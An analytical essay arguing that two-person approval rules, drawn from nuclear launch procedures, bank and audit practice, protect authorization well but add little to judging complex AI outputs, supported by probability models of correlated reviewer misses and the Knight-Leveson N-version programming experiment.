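# Why Two-Person Rules Transfer Poorly from Authorizing Actions to Judging Complex AI Outputs

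## What the two-person rule is and what it requires

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to take part before a sensitive action can go ahead. Its best-known use is in handling nuclear weapons, where no single US officer can launch a land-based missile and no technician may work alone on a warhead. Banks use the rule for vaults, companies use it for large payments, and system administrators use it for commands that could expose or destroy data. It protects against both malice and error because one person's act is not enough.

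Many people now propose the same arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI), with two people checking and signing an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. Knowing what the second person does in the original setting helps in judging whether this will work, and the US military has published many of the relevant documents.

### The Air Force's rule

The US military calls the rule the Two-Person Concept. People usually quote it from the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), Air Force Instruction 91-104. ("Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons.) That instruction is no longer in force, because the Air Force merged it into Instruction 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), in March 2020. The Air Force amended the new instruction in April 2022, but the substance of the rule has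 barely changed.

In 2013 the Air Force described the rule's aim as stopping a lone person from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. An incorrect act is a mistake, such as connecting the wrong cable. An unauthorized procedure may be technically perfect, but nobody entitled to order it has done so. The 2020 wording is more modest and says the aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for either. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) is similarly cautious. Its glossary defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen.

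The two-person rule applies in no-lone zones, areas marked out by each unit where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task. In the Minuteman missile fields of South Dakota, according to the National Park Service, people inside such a zone had to keep each other in sight at all times. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in the zone has the *opportunity* to tamper with something, even if he touches nothing. But a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's view, if it gives no access to the weapon.

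A Two-Person Concept team consists of at least two people, and under the 2013 instruction each of them must meet five requirements:

1. Each holds a certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, a continuing check on health, conduct and state of mind.
2. Each knows the nuclear surety requirements of the task.
3. Each can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure.
4. Each has completed nuclear surety training.
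5. Each has an assignment to the task in question.

The 2020 list has nearly the same wording, except that a commander must now authorize the team members and a supervisor must verify that they qualify. The reliability and assignment requirements concern whether a person is trusted and entitled to take part. The rest concern knowledge, and the most important of these is the ability to detect an incorrect act, because without it the second person could watch a mistake and not recognize it.

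Several smaller provisions also restrict who counts toward a team. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team together. Someone who does not qualify, such as a visiting tradesman, may enter a no-lone zone for a specific job only if a full team escorts him, and he does not count as a second person. The guard who controls entry to the zone cannot count as the second person for somebody working inside it. Team members must also take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong procedure and must report it to a supervisor.

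### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The Minuteman is the US land-based intercontinental missile. Two officers at a time watch over a group of missiles from an underground capsule, the launch control center, in shifts that now last 24 hours. Most public descriptions of the launch concern the Minuteman II, which the Air Force has retired, and the older safety rules are easier to find than the current ones. The details below therefore mix periods, but the general pattern is stable.

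1. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the loudspeaker. Only the president can authorize a launch, and the crew cannot see or question the president. So far they have a string of characters and no reason to believe it.

2. The officers open a small red steel safe. It holds the launch keys and the documents for authenticating messages, as University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes. At the start of the shift the crew secured it with two combination locks, so that neither officer could open it alone. Here the lock does the comparing: the combination that each officer dials must match the one set in it.

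3. Both officers compare the code in the message with a sealed authenticator, a sealed packet containing a verification code that reached the capsule beforehand. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), which later editions have replaced, both had to authenticate the order before either could begin an enabling or launch command. One officer could sleep during a quiet shift, but both had to be awake whenever the authenticator container was unlocked and its contents present.

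4. The officers take their keys, insert them in their consoles and strap themselves in. The commander calls out the letters and numbers of the code, and the deputy checks each one against the message and repeats it aloud. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* gives a sample: "Bravo", "Bravo", "Alpha", "Alpha".

5. The missile needs a code of its own before it will arm. An Air Force officer quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, likens this step to cocking a pistol. A decoder inside each missile tests the incoming code, so no human judgment enters.

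6. The officers turn their keys at the same moment. In the Minuteman II capsule the two switches were 12 feet apart, out of one person's reach. On the Minuteman III the crew must turn a key and three further switches together. There is nothing to compare at this step; the protection is distance.

7. The crew has now cast one "vote", and a launch takes two. A second crew, in another control center or in an airborne command post, has to authenticate the order and concur. The 1996 rules also set a delay after any single launch command, at least 30 minutes on some versions of the system and six hours on another, so that other control centers had time to notice it and cancel it.

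Public accounts differ on when the crew opens the safe. In the Park Service's account, the crew verifies the message first. The Arkansas appendix places the authentication documents inside the same safe, which would mean opening it first. Either way, two people must cooperate to reach the keys, and both must find that the message matches.

The officers always compare against something that other people fixed before the shift began, such as a packet, a combination or a checklist. Each of these is a *reference standard*, meaning a written order, code, list or procedure, settled beforehand, against which somebody can compare an act. The standard leaves the second officer with a narrow question that anyone who can read would answer the same way. If the codes agree, the crew proceeds. If the console shows a launch command and no authenticated order has arrived, the 1996 rules require the crew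 to start blocking the launch immediately.

A story from the Park Service's tour of the control center shows how little discretion this leaves. A facility manager arriving for duty once read his entry code to the crew backwards. They asked whether he was sure that was how he wanted to say it. He missed the hint and had to go back to the air base to have his codes checked again, even though the crew seem to have had a fair idea that he was harmless.

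Crews practise until they can compare the codes without effort. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported on a launch demonstration at Vandenberg, the California base where missile officers train, in which the operators confirmed each item of a long checklist aloud. Ana Garzon, a code controller, told a Department of Defense news team that in a real case authenticating the message would be automatic: "We're not even going to have to think about it." That makes sense for matching two codes under extreme stress. The crew does not assess whether the attack is real or the response wise. Major Harold Hering lost his Air Force career after asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

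### Competence as well as a second body

Short statements of the two-person rule tend to leave out what the second person must know. In the Department of Energy's glossary entry *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, for example, the concept ensures that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. Any two people would satisfy that definition. But the department's chapter on actual work with explosives, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, requires each of the two to have technical knowledge of the task and be in a position to detect an incorrect or unauthorized operation. A competent colleague who is facing away from the work does not meet that requirement.

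Airlines offer a comparison. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, and many aviation authorities responded by requiring two crew members in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a cabin attendant came in. An attendant can open the door, raise an alarm, and perhaps deter someone by being there, all of which has some value. But an attendant without a pilot's training may not notice that the remaining pilot has set the wrong altitude. Under the Air Force's definition the two of them would not be a team. (German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017.)

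The Air Force ensures competence mostly by teaching officers a procedure and testing them on it. The Arkansas appendix describes two to three months of initial training at Vandenberg, including 25 to 30 sessions in a simulator that reproduces the control center, followed by another month or two at the missile base. Examiners then test every required skill in a final simulator session. The new officer also briefs the operations commander face to face, and the commander certifies him as fit for duty. Training continues every month. For nuclear surety, the U.S. Air Force (2020) requires instructor-led classes, a refresher every 15 months, and a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 percent. Anyone who scores lower goes through remedial training and takes a different test before performing nuclear duties.

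All this is possible because there is a procedure to teach. The 2020 instruction requires personnel to perform nuclear surety procedures "exactly as written". Specialists work out these procedures in advance, and the technical orders that contain them go to the Air Force's safety center for certification at least 120 days before their intended use. So an officer can be fully competent as a second person without being able to design a warhead or even explain the order of the steps, as long as he knows what each step looks like when done properly.

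If the Air Force's authorized procedures do not cover a fault in a loaded weapon system, the command concerned must consult the engineers and safety authorities responsible for that system. On aircraft with nuclear weapons aboard, crews must identify faults from the system's built-in tests "rather than determinations by field-level personnel". The two certified and trained people on the spot may not decide together what is probably wrong. This seems to me the most informative detail in the rules, because it shows the limit of what the Air Force trusts two-person teams to do.

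### The same idea in computing and business

Computer security took up the two-key idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists *separation of privilege* among its design principles. Under this principle, a mechanism that needs two keys to unlock is more robust than one that needs only one. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that different people, programs or organizations can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock the mechanism. They gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples.

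Businesses had their own version of the rule, which did not come from missile procedures. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, calls it *separation of duty*. A company splits a transaction into parts and gives each part to a different employee. One authorizes a purchase, another records that the goods have arrived, another records the invoice, and another authorizes the payment. An employee who wants to pay a fictitious supplier then needs accomplices. The records also have to agree with each other, so an honest mistake in one tends to show up when it is compared with the others.

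Cloud computing companies now offer the rule as a feature. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets a customer name a team of approvers and decide how many of them must agree before a protected operation runs. In all these cases the main protection comes from dividing keys or duties among different people. That is enough against a thief, a stolen password or a forged invoice, which may explain why people who borrow the rule so often leave out the Air Force's requirement about detecting incorrect acts.

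### What reviewers of AI systems receive

AI systems now give reviewers a different kind of thing to approve, such as a code change that runs to thousands of lines across dozens of files, a research report with its own data analysis and citations, or a mathematical proof many pages long. A company can easily require two people to approve each of these, but the reviewers usually have no sealed packet containing the right answer. Someone reviewing the code may have a specification and some tests, which cover part of what could be wrong, while someone reviewing the research report may have little beyond their own knowledge of the field. Approval is enough to authorize a launch, but a proof with a gap still has the gap after two people sign it.

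The reviewers may also have the same gaps in their knowledge. Identical training works well for two missile officers because it covers the whole procedure they are watching. But two programmers with the same training, reading code that neither fully understands, could miss the same flaw for the same reason, and a fluent explanation from the AI system could mislead them both. The question is how much a second person adds in that situation, and which parts of overseeing AI are similar enough to work in a launch control center for the two-person rule to still be effective.

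## Authorizing an action and judging an output

When a company treasurer approves a payment, she gives the accounts clerk permission to send it, which nobody may do until she signs. If she had the power to approve the payment and knew what she was signing, that is enough to make it authorized, even if approving it was a poor decision.

Suppose the same treasurer signs off on a calculation of the company's tax bill. Her signature may be required to file the return, and to that extent it also authorizes an action. But signing doesn't change the calculation. If a subsidiary was left out, it is still missing after both she and her deputy have signed.

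*Authorization* is a decision by an entitled person to allow a specified action. It can go wrong in a few definite ways: the person lacked the power, the action differed from the one she approved, or somebody forged the decision. Records can usually show which of these happened. *Judging an output* means deciding whether it is correct, safe or honest. The reviewer's decision doesn't make it so, and she can be wrong however much authority the organization gives her.

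Reviewers often authorize an action and judge an output with one click. A programmer who approves a code change both permits its release and vouches that the code is sound, but the system records the same single approval whether or not she understood the code.

### Procedures that settle the answer and procedures that search for it

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguishes procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure itself. He was writing about fair shares rather than approvals, but his contrast makes the difference between authorizing an action and judging an output more exact.

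Gambling has no separate standard for a fair outcome. If people bet voluntarily, at fair odds and without cheating, any resulting distribution of money among them is fair. Rawls called this *pure procedural justice*. A criminal trial has a separate standard, because the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offense. But no rules of evidence will always lead to that result. Rawls called this *imperfect procedural justice*, and he pointed out that a court can convict an innocent man when everyone has followed the law and nobody is at fault.

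Authorizing an action resembles the betting. Within the limits of the treasurer's powers, a payment is authorized because she approved it, and it has no further standard to meet. Rawls also required that the procedure actually take place, since a distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it. Likewise, a payment that the treasurer would certainly have approved is not authorized unless she actually approves it.

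Judging an output resembles a trial, because the output is either defective or not before anyone reviews it, just as a defendant is either guilty or not before the trial begins. Careful and honest reviewers can follow every rule and still pass a bad output, so a record of compliance does not show that the output is good.

The missile crew is a slightly awkward case. The president's decision authorizes the launch, and the two officers only have to find out whether he made it. That is a question of fact, so strictly speaking they too are judging something, but they have an unusually good way of answering it. Rawls also had a name for this, *perfect procedural justice*, in which a separate standard exists and some procedure is sure to meet it. In his example, one person cuts a cake knowing that he'll get the last piece. Rawls thought such cases rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake.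 Comparing a message with a sealed authenticator comes close to one, because people built the standard in advance for this comparison.

The two-person rule in a launch control center depends on an authority that decides whether the launch may go ahead, and on a quick and nearly certain way to learn what it decided. Someone reading an AI system's research report usually has neither such an authority nor such a way to check.

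### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering began training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg in 1973. On Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he said he was "very satisfied" with the checks at the crew level, including the two-person arrangements in the capsule. But he was troubled by a classroom discussion of striking first, in which his instructors described elaborate safeguards for everyone below the president and none for the president himself.

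After class Hering asked the instructor about it, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. His letter mentioned the possibility of an "invalid, unlawful order" and asked how he could be sure he was taking part in a justifiable act. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with a conflict of conscience. About six days before graduation, the Air Force took him off the course. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force told a Board of Inquiry that this information was beyond his "need to know". Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. After two years of appeals he had to leave the service and became a truck driver.

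His question contains several questions, and the crew's check answers only one of them:

- Did the order come from the president? The codes answer this.
- Is the order lawful? The codes contain no information about it.
- Is the president sane, and is the attack justified? The codes contain no information about this either.

An order that a president sends through the proper channels during a mental breakdown is still authentic, and both officers would correctly authenticate it. Adding more officers would not change the result, because none of them would have anything to compare the president's state of mind with.

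The Air Force's refusal was harsh, but a launch crew is the wrong group to make this judgment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, summarized an expert's explanation that launch operators check only the president's identity and are unlikely to have the time, information, qualifications or authority to assess whether the order is legal. Of these four, the Air Force could grant only authority by signing a paper. An officer underground with full authority to judge the order, but only a string of characters and a few minutes, would still not know enough to do it.

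Military law seems to recognize the same limit. Officers must refuse an order that is obviously illegal to someone on the spot, but they have no duty to resist one whose legality is uncertain.

### Certifying that an order is valid and that it is legal

*The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018) proposes that two senior officials certify an order before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. At present the defense secretary has no formal part in the decision, and Arms Control Today (2018) noted that, contrary to widespread belief, he does not confirm the order. Congress had not legislated on the launch decision by 2022, according to Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022).

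*Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, a Texas National Security Review article opposing limits on the president's launch authority, describes the two certificates as "two added layers of verification". The description fits the defense secretary's certificate well. He would answer the crew's question earlier in the chain and, unlike the crew, could speak to the president. His signature would guard against a hacker, a technical fault that mimicked an order, or a rogue aide carrying the codes.

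The attorney general would have a different sort of job. Betts and Waxman list some of the legal questions he might face, including when a president may strike first without explicit authorization from Congress, what international law applies to the strike, and how to interpret that law in the circumstances. They deliberately leave these for him to answer when the case arises. He would have a body of law to work from but no agreed answer to check against. Two able lawyers could reach opposite conclusions, and his certifying an illegal strike would not make it legal.

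The certificate could still do a great deal of good. The launch could not lawfully proceed without it, so it would work as a third key, held by someone who can decide independently of the president. Betts and Waxman expect the extra step to widen the discussion and allow more time, perhaps enough for the cabinet to remove a president who had lost his reason. If the attorney general refused, officers lower down would have firmer grounds for refusing too. These benefits come from his role in authorizing the launch and depend little on whether he judges international law better than the president's other advisers.

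*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman 2017) proposed requiring a certificate that the order is legal. The 2018 article allows officials to certify instead that somebody has carried out a "meaningful review" of its legality. This is easier to sign honestly, because an official can be much surer that a review took place than that it reached the right answer. But someone still has to decide which reviews are meaningful, a problem accountants have long experience with.

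### What a signature on a review proves

Managers of US listed companies routinely review the accounts. They might compare each month's revenue with the forecast, look into any large difference, and sign a form. Outside auditors then have to decide whether these reviews would catch an error, and the quickest way is to look for the signature. Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those auditors, wrote in *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013) that checking that somebody signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works.

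Auditors were told to find out what the reviewer did. This included how precise the reviewer's expectations were, where those expectations and the data came from, how large a difference had to be before the reviewer looked into it, and what the reviewer then did. It also included whether the reviewer looked at total revenue or at revenue by product and location, where an error is easier to see. Auditors also have to consider the reviewer's "competence and authority", which are separate requirements, since a signature on a payment order needs only authority.

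One of the staff's examples shows how a reviewer can do a check properly and sign off honestly on accounts that are wrong. A company may have a check designed to find errors in the recorded amounts that customers owe, but it may not be precise enough to show that some of those customers are far behind on their payments and that their debts are worth much less than recorded.

The staff also reminded auditors that finding no errors in the accounts does not show that a control works, and that they have to test the control itself. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by the board's 2010 inspections, the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the client's internal controls. Those cases involved many kinds of failings, and the figure does not show how many came from trusting signatures. The inspectors did find that some firms relied too heavily on management reviews without asking whether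 the reviews covered the risk in question.

Such an alert is staff guidance and does not create new rules, but it has some weight as evidence about people because it comes from inspectors who had seen many signed forms. For a complex income tax calculation, they suggested combining a competent person's review of the whole with other types of control over its key parts. They did not suggest having another manager read and sign the same calculation.

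### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests of how far a task resembles authorization. Each is a matter of degree.

1. *Does a reference standard exist beforehand?* The launch crew has a sealed code. The attorney general has statutes and treaties, which guide him without fixing the answer. A reviewer of a research report usually has less than either.

2. *Does approval itself settle the matter?* Once the president has ordered a launch, nothing is left to settle about whether he ordered it. Once a manager has approved a tax calculation, it may still be wrong.

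3. *Can a trained person see a deviation in the time allowed?* The Air Force goes to some trouble to make sure of this. Under the 2013 instruction, U.S. Air Force units fix wires with marked or numbered seals across certain switches, covers and levers, and train crews to recognize the marks. Deciding whether someone has interfered with the equipment behind a cover would take an engineer. Deciding whether the wire is broken takes a glance, and if it is, the unit has to keep control of the weapon system while it investigates.

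4. *Can somebody certify competence in advance?* Examiners can test whether an officer knows a written procedure. It's much harder to certify that a reviewer will understand next month's output, since nobody yet knows what it will contain or what knowledge it will call for.

5. *Is the failure feared one person's will, and not a mistake that both could make?* One officer may want to launch without an order, but it would be a strange coincidence if the officer beside him wanted to as well. An error in a tax calculation needs no coincidence. Two managers who learned the same wrong rule will both approve it.

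The table applies the tests to the tasks described above. The marks are rough judgments, and someone who knows the work could dispute several of them.

| Task | Standard beforehand | Approval settles it | Deviation visible in time | Competence certifiable | Fear is one person's will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch crew matches a code | Yes | Yes, the president's | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Defense secretary confirms that the president gave the order | Yes | Yes, the president's | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
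| Attorney general certifies that a first strike is legal | Partly | Only permission to proceed | Doubtful | Partly | Partly |
| Manager reviews a complex tax calculation | Partly | No | Sometimes | Partly | Sometimes, if fraud is the worry |

The attorney general's row is mixed. Someone who mainly fears a reckless president will value the attorney general's signature highly, but someone who fears that the whole cabinet has misread the law or the intelligence will value it much less.

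The last column also shows that the kind of document doesn't determine how much a second reviewer helps. A company may require two people to approve a code change because one programmer might plant something malicious in it. A second reviewer can help a lot with that, for much the same reason that a second officer does. If the company instead worries that the code is subtly wrong in a way its programmers don't understand, two approvals give much weaker protection.

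### The argument in steps

The case against carrying the two-person rule over to complex outputs runs as follows.

1. A second person stops a failure only if the first person has caused it or let it pass, and the second person then notices it and refuses to go along.
2. The second person can notice it only if, with the knowledge, standards and time available, a faulty act or output looks different from a good one.
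3. The second person will notice what the first one missed only if the cause of the first person's failure has not affected them both.
4. So a second person helps only against failures that this person can detect and does not share.
5. In authorization the main failure is usually that somebody acts without a valid order. A reference standard makes this visible, and the second person doesn't share the first one's motive.
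6. In judging a complex output the main failure is often a defect that only expert knowledge would reveal. The reviewers often lack that knowledge, lack the same parts of it, and read the same persuasive explanation.
7. So a second person usually adds a lot to authorization and often adds little to the judging of complex outputs.

Step 1 seems to have an exception. In the Minuteman II capsule, the keys were too far apart for one officer to turn both, so he could not launch alone even if his colleague was asleep and noticed nothing.

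The two-person rule works for missile launches because the crew's default is to do nothing. An officer turns the key only after finding a positive match, so an officer who is in doubt doesn't launch. Reviewers of AI outputs mostly look for a defect and approve if they don't find one, so a reviewer who understands very little may approve very readily. A company could instead require positive evidence that the output is right before anyone approves it, but then most of the protection would come from that evidence, and a second signature would only confirm that it exists.

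Step 3 is a matter of degree. People also miss things because they are tired, skip a page or answer the phone. A colleague who reads the same page on another day may well catch such a slip, so a second reviewer is worth having for these errors, however complex the output. The argument is strongest when the cause is lasting and common to both people, such as a gap in their profession's knowledge or a false claim that sounds right to anyone with their training.

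Steps 5 and 6 usually hold, but each has exceptions. Two officers might conspire. Slate also reports that Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer who later studied nuclear command for Congress, said he had worked out how to launch missiles by himself. If he was right, the system had a gap that the rule was meant to close. Plenty of AI outputs are simple enough for any two attentive people to check, and Step 6 does not apply to those.

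### Whether the rule fails, or only its conditions

A defender of the two-person rule can object that none of this counts against the rule. The Air Force requires each member of a team to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, so two reviewers who cannot detect the defects in an AI system's output are not a two-person team by its definition. On this view, the company has not applied the rule, because its reviewers are unqualified.

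The objection is right about the text, and it is a fair complaint against anyone who copies the number two and leaves out the rest. But it doesn't justify using the rule for complex outputs, because the rule does not create the conditions it needs. In the missile force, other people have created those conditions, and done most of the hard thinking, before two officers sit down together. A company that adopts the rule for AI outputs requires its reviewers to be able to detect mistakes, but it doesn't get the procedures and examinations that would make them able to.

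A second difficulty is that the Air Force's list doesn't require the two people to differ in what they know. Two reviewers could satisfy every item on it, with good records, proper training and an excellent general ability to find mistakes, and still miss the same mistakes. In missile work, a written procedure makes up for this, but a long proof or a new kind of data analysis has no such procedure.

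A defender of two-person rules could also require that the two reviewers not be prone to the same mistakes. That would improve the rule, but it is a new requirement and hard to check. An organization can look up whether two people have passed a test, but to learn whether they overlook the same defects, it needs to know what both of them missed, which their signatures don't show.

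## What a second person adds, in numbers

Simple probability helps to estimate how much a second person adds, both in authorizing an action and in judging an output. The worked examples use illustrative round numbers to keep the sums easy, and nobody has measured these probabilities for real crews or reviewers.

### A forbidden act and a watchful partner

Suppose an officer working alone attempts a forbidden act on one shift in 1,000, and nothing stops him. Now he gets a partner. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the partner colludes. If the partner is honest, there is still a 1 in 100 chance that he misses what is happening. So the chance that the partner fails to stop the act is:

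0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01099

The risk on any shift is then 0.001 × 0.01099, or about 1.1 in 100,000. Without the partner it was 1 in 1,000, so the partner cuts it about 91-fold. Either member of a crew might be the one who starts, which roughly doubles the risk, but two officers working alone would also have twice the risk of one, so the reduction is still about 91-fold.

About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from honest partners who miss the act, and the rest from collusion. A partner who never colluded but still missed one act in 100 would cut the original risk 100-fold, hardly better than 91-fold. A partner who never missed anything but colluded as often as before would cut it 1,000-fold. This supports the Air Force's insistence that each team member be able to detect an incorrect act. A partner like the cabin attendant in the cockpit, if they missed half of all wrong acts,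 would only halve the risk.

The calculation also assumes that the partner is no more likely to collude on the day the officer wants to act than on any other day. That may be wrong if officers can choose their partners or sound them out over months of shared shifts. If the partner had a 1 in 20 chance of colluding on that day, the two-person rule would cut the risk only about 17-fold.

### Why two reviewers catch less than they seem to

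The usual danger in judging an output is that honest reviewers miss a defect, and some defects are much harder to see than others. Suppose, again for illustration, that half the defects in an AI system's outputs are plain and half are obscure, and that a reviewer misses 10% of the plain ones and 95% of the obscure ones.

On average the reviewer misses 52.5% of defects and catches 47.5%. A second reviewer with the same training now reads the same outputs without conferring with the first. It's tempting to say that both will miss 0.525 × 0.525 of the defects, or 27.6%, so that together they catch 72.4%. In fact they catch 54.4%:

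- Both miss a plain defect with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%.
- Both miss an obscure defect with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.
- The average of the two is about 45.6%, which leaves 54.4% caught.

The second reviewer adds about 7 percentage points, not the 25 that the simple calculation gives. About 90% of the defects the first reviewer misses are obscure, though obscure defects make up only half of the total. The second reviewer therefore mostly faces the defects that people with this training find hardest, and catches only 13% of what the first reviewer missed.

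The general result follows in four steps.

1. Let *m* be the miss rate of a particular defect, meaning the chance that a reviewer drawn at random from some pool misses it. Different defects have different values of *m*.
2. If two reviewers from the pool work separately, the chance that both miss that defect is *m*².
3. For a defect picked at random, the chance that both miss it is the average of *m*² over all defects, written E[*m*²].
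4. The variance of *m*, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, is by definition E[*m*²] − (E[*m*])². Rearranging gives:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = (E[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

The chance that both reviewers miss a defect is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across defects. In the example this is 0.276 + 0.181, or 0.456 after rounding. Because variance can't be negative, squaring the average miss rate never overstates the chance of a shared miss, and it is exact only if every defect is equally hard to see.

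The result goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They were studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and a computer takes the answer that most of the programs give. Duplicate hardware works well because parts wear out at different times, but a design mistake is there from the start, and several teams may make the same one. In their version of the formula, inputs to a program take the place of defects, and programs take the place of reviewers. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues proved the same thing for repeated searches for faults in one program, which is closer to what reviewers do.

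How much this matters depends on the spread of difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with the condition chosen at random. Both land tails 26% of the time, only slightly more than the 25% expected if they were independent. But the effect is much larger in their hypothetical population of programs that fail, on average, on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would make failure more than 100,000 times rarer. With a spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, the vote made failure only about 100 times rarer, and it took 17 programs to match the reliability of five independent ones.

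The same happens with reviewers. In the example of plain and obscure defects, three reviewers catch 57% and ten catch 70%. It takes twelve to reach the 72.4% that the simple calculation gave for two.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers never influence each other, so its estimate is fairly generous for pairs with the same training. If the second reviewer reads the first one's comments before starting, or both read the same persuasive summary, they may miss even more of the same errors.

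### Reviewers who find different things difficult

The pool matters too, because a defect that is obscure to programmers may be obvious to an accountant. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If *a* is a defect's miss rate for one kind of reviewer and *b* its miss rate for another, then:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

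The covariance is positive when the two kinds of reviewer tend to find the same defects difficult, and negative when one tends to catch what the other misses. In the negative case, a pair catches more defects than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

With the same illustrative figures, a second reviewer with the opposite strengths would miss 95% of the defects that are plain to the first and 10% of those that are obscure to the first. Each reviewer would still catch only 47.5% alone. But both would miss a given defect only 9.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.95), so together they would catch 90.5%, compared with 54.4% for two reviewers with identical strengths.

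Littlewood and colleagues report data from an experiment with computer science students and simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters trained some students to check programs by reading the code and others to test them by running them. Each of the two programs contained eight errors, planted to measure how many people find. The students differed a lot in what they missed. Only 15% of the checkers missed one particular error, compared with 94% of the testers. For another error, 81% of the checkers missed it, compared with 28% of the testers.

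In that program, one checker missed 44% of the errors on average. If two checkers missed errors independently, both would miss 19%, but because some errors are harder to find than others, the figure rises to 25%. A checker and a tester together would miss 18%, even though testers alone missed more errors than checkers. In the other program the difference was smaller, with the mixed pair missing 20% and two checkers missing 23.5%.

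Littlewood and colleagues calculated the joint figures from the individual results of 27 student checkers and 36 student testers, assuming that the two members of a pair would work separately. No students worked in pairs. The percentages are rough because the study included only 16 errors and no professionals, but the large differences on individual errors make it hard to believe that everyone finds the same things difficult.

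### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of independence comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program was a simplified piece of missile defense that had to decide from a set of radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor.

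The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could use any reference books. Each received 15 sample inputs with the right answers. A finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. This left 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a run if any of the 241 values it produced was wrong.

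Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 joint failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Under independence, the test statistic that Knight and Leveson used would exceed 2.33 about once in 100 times, and its value was 100.51.

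About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs, and some show how people working separately can make the same mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students checked whether the angle between them was 180 degrees and forgot that it can also be zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is right in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the comparison they had to use. The researchers thought none of the common faults came from an unclear specification, and blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis.

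The programmers' different backgrounds didn't prevent shared faults. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities. One of the most experienced programmers, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

### The critics and later experiments

The result annoyed promoters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight control programs. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

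In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two programs can have different faults and still fail on the same input, as many of theirs had. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had since tested for independence in 20 programs from four universities, using methods close to UCLA's, and had also rejected it.

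The reply seems convincing on independence. The critics may have been right that better methods would leave fewer faults, but the remaining faults would not necessarily be independent. Ordinary testing probably finds the easy faults first, so those that survive may be the ones that several people would make and several testers would miss.

The critics had a better case that the method is useful. An average single program in the Knight and Leveson experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40, roughly a 17-fold improvement. Independent failures would have brought the figure down to roughly one in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded only that their programs did not fail independently and that people should not assume independence when predicting the reliability of critical systems, and they never said that the method was useless.

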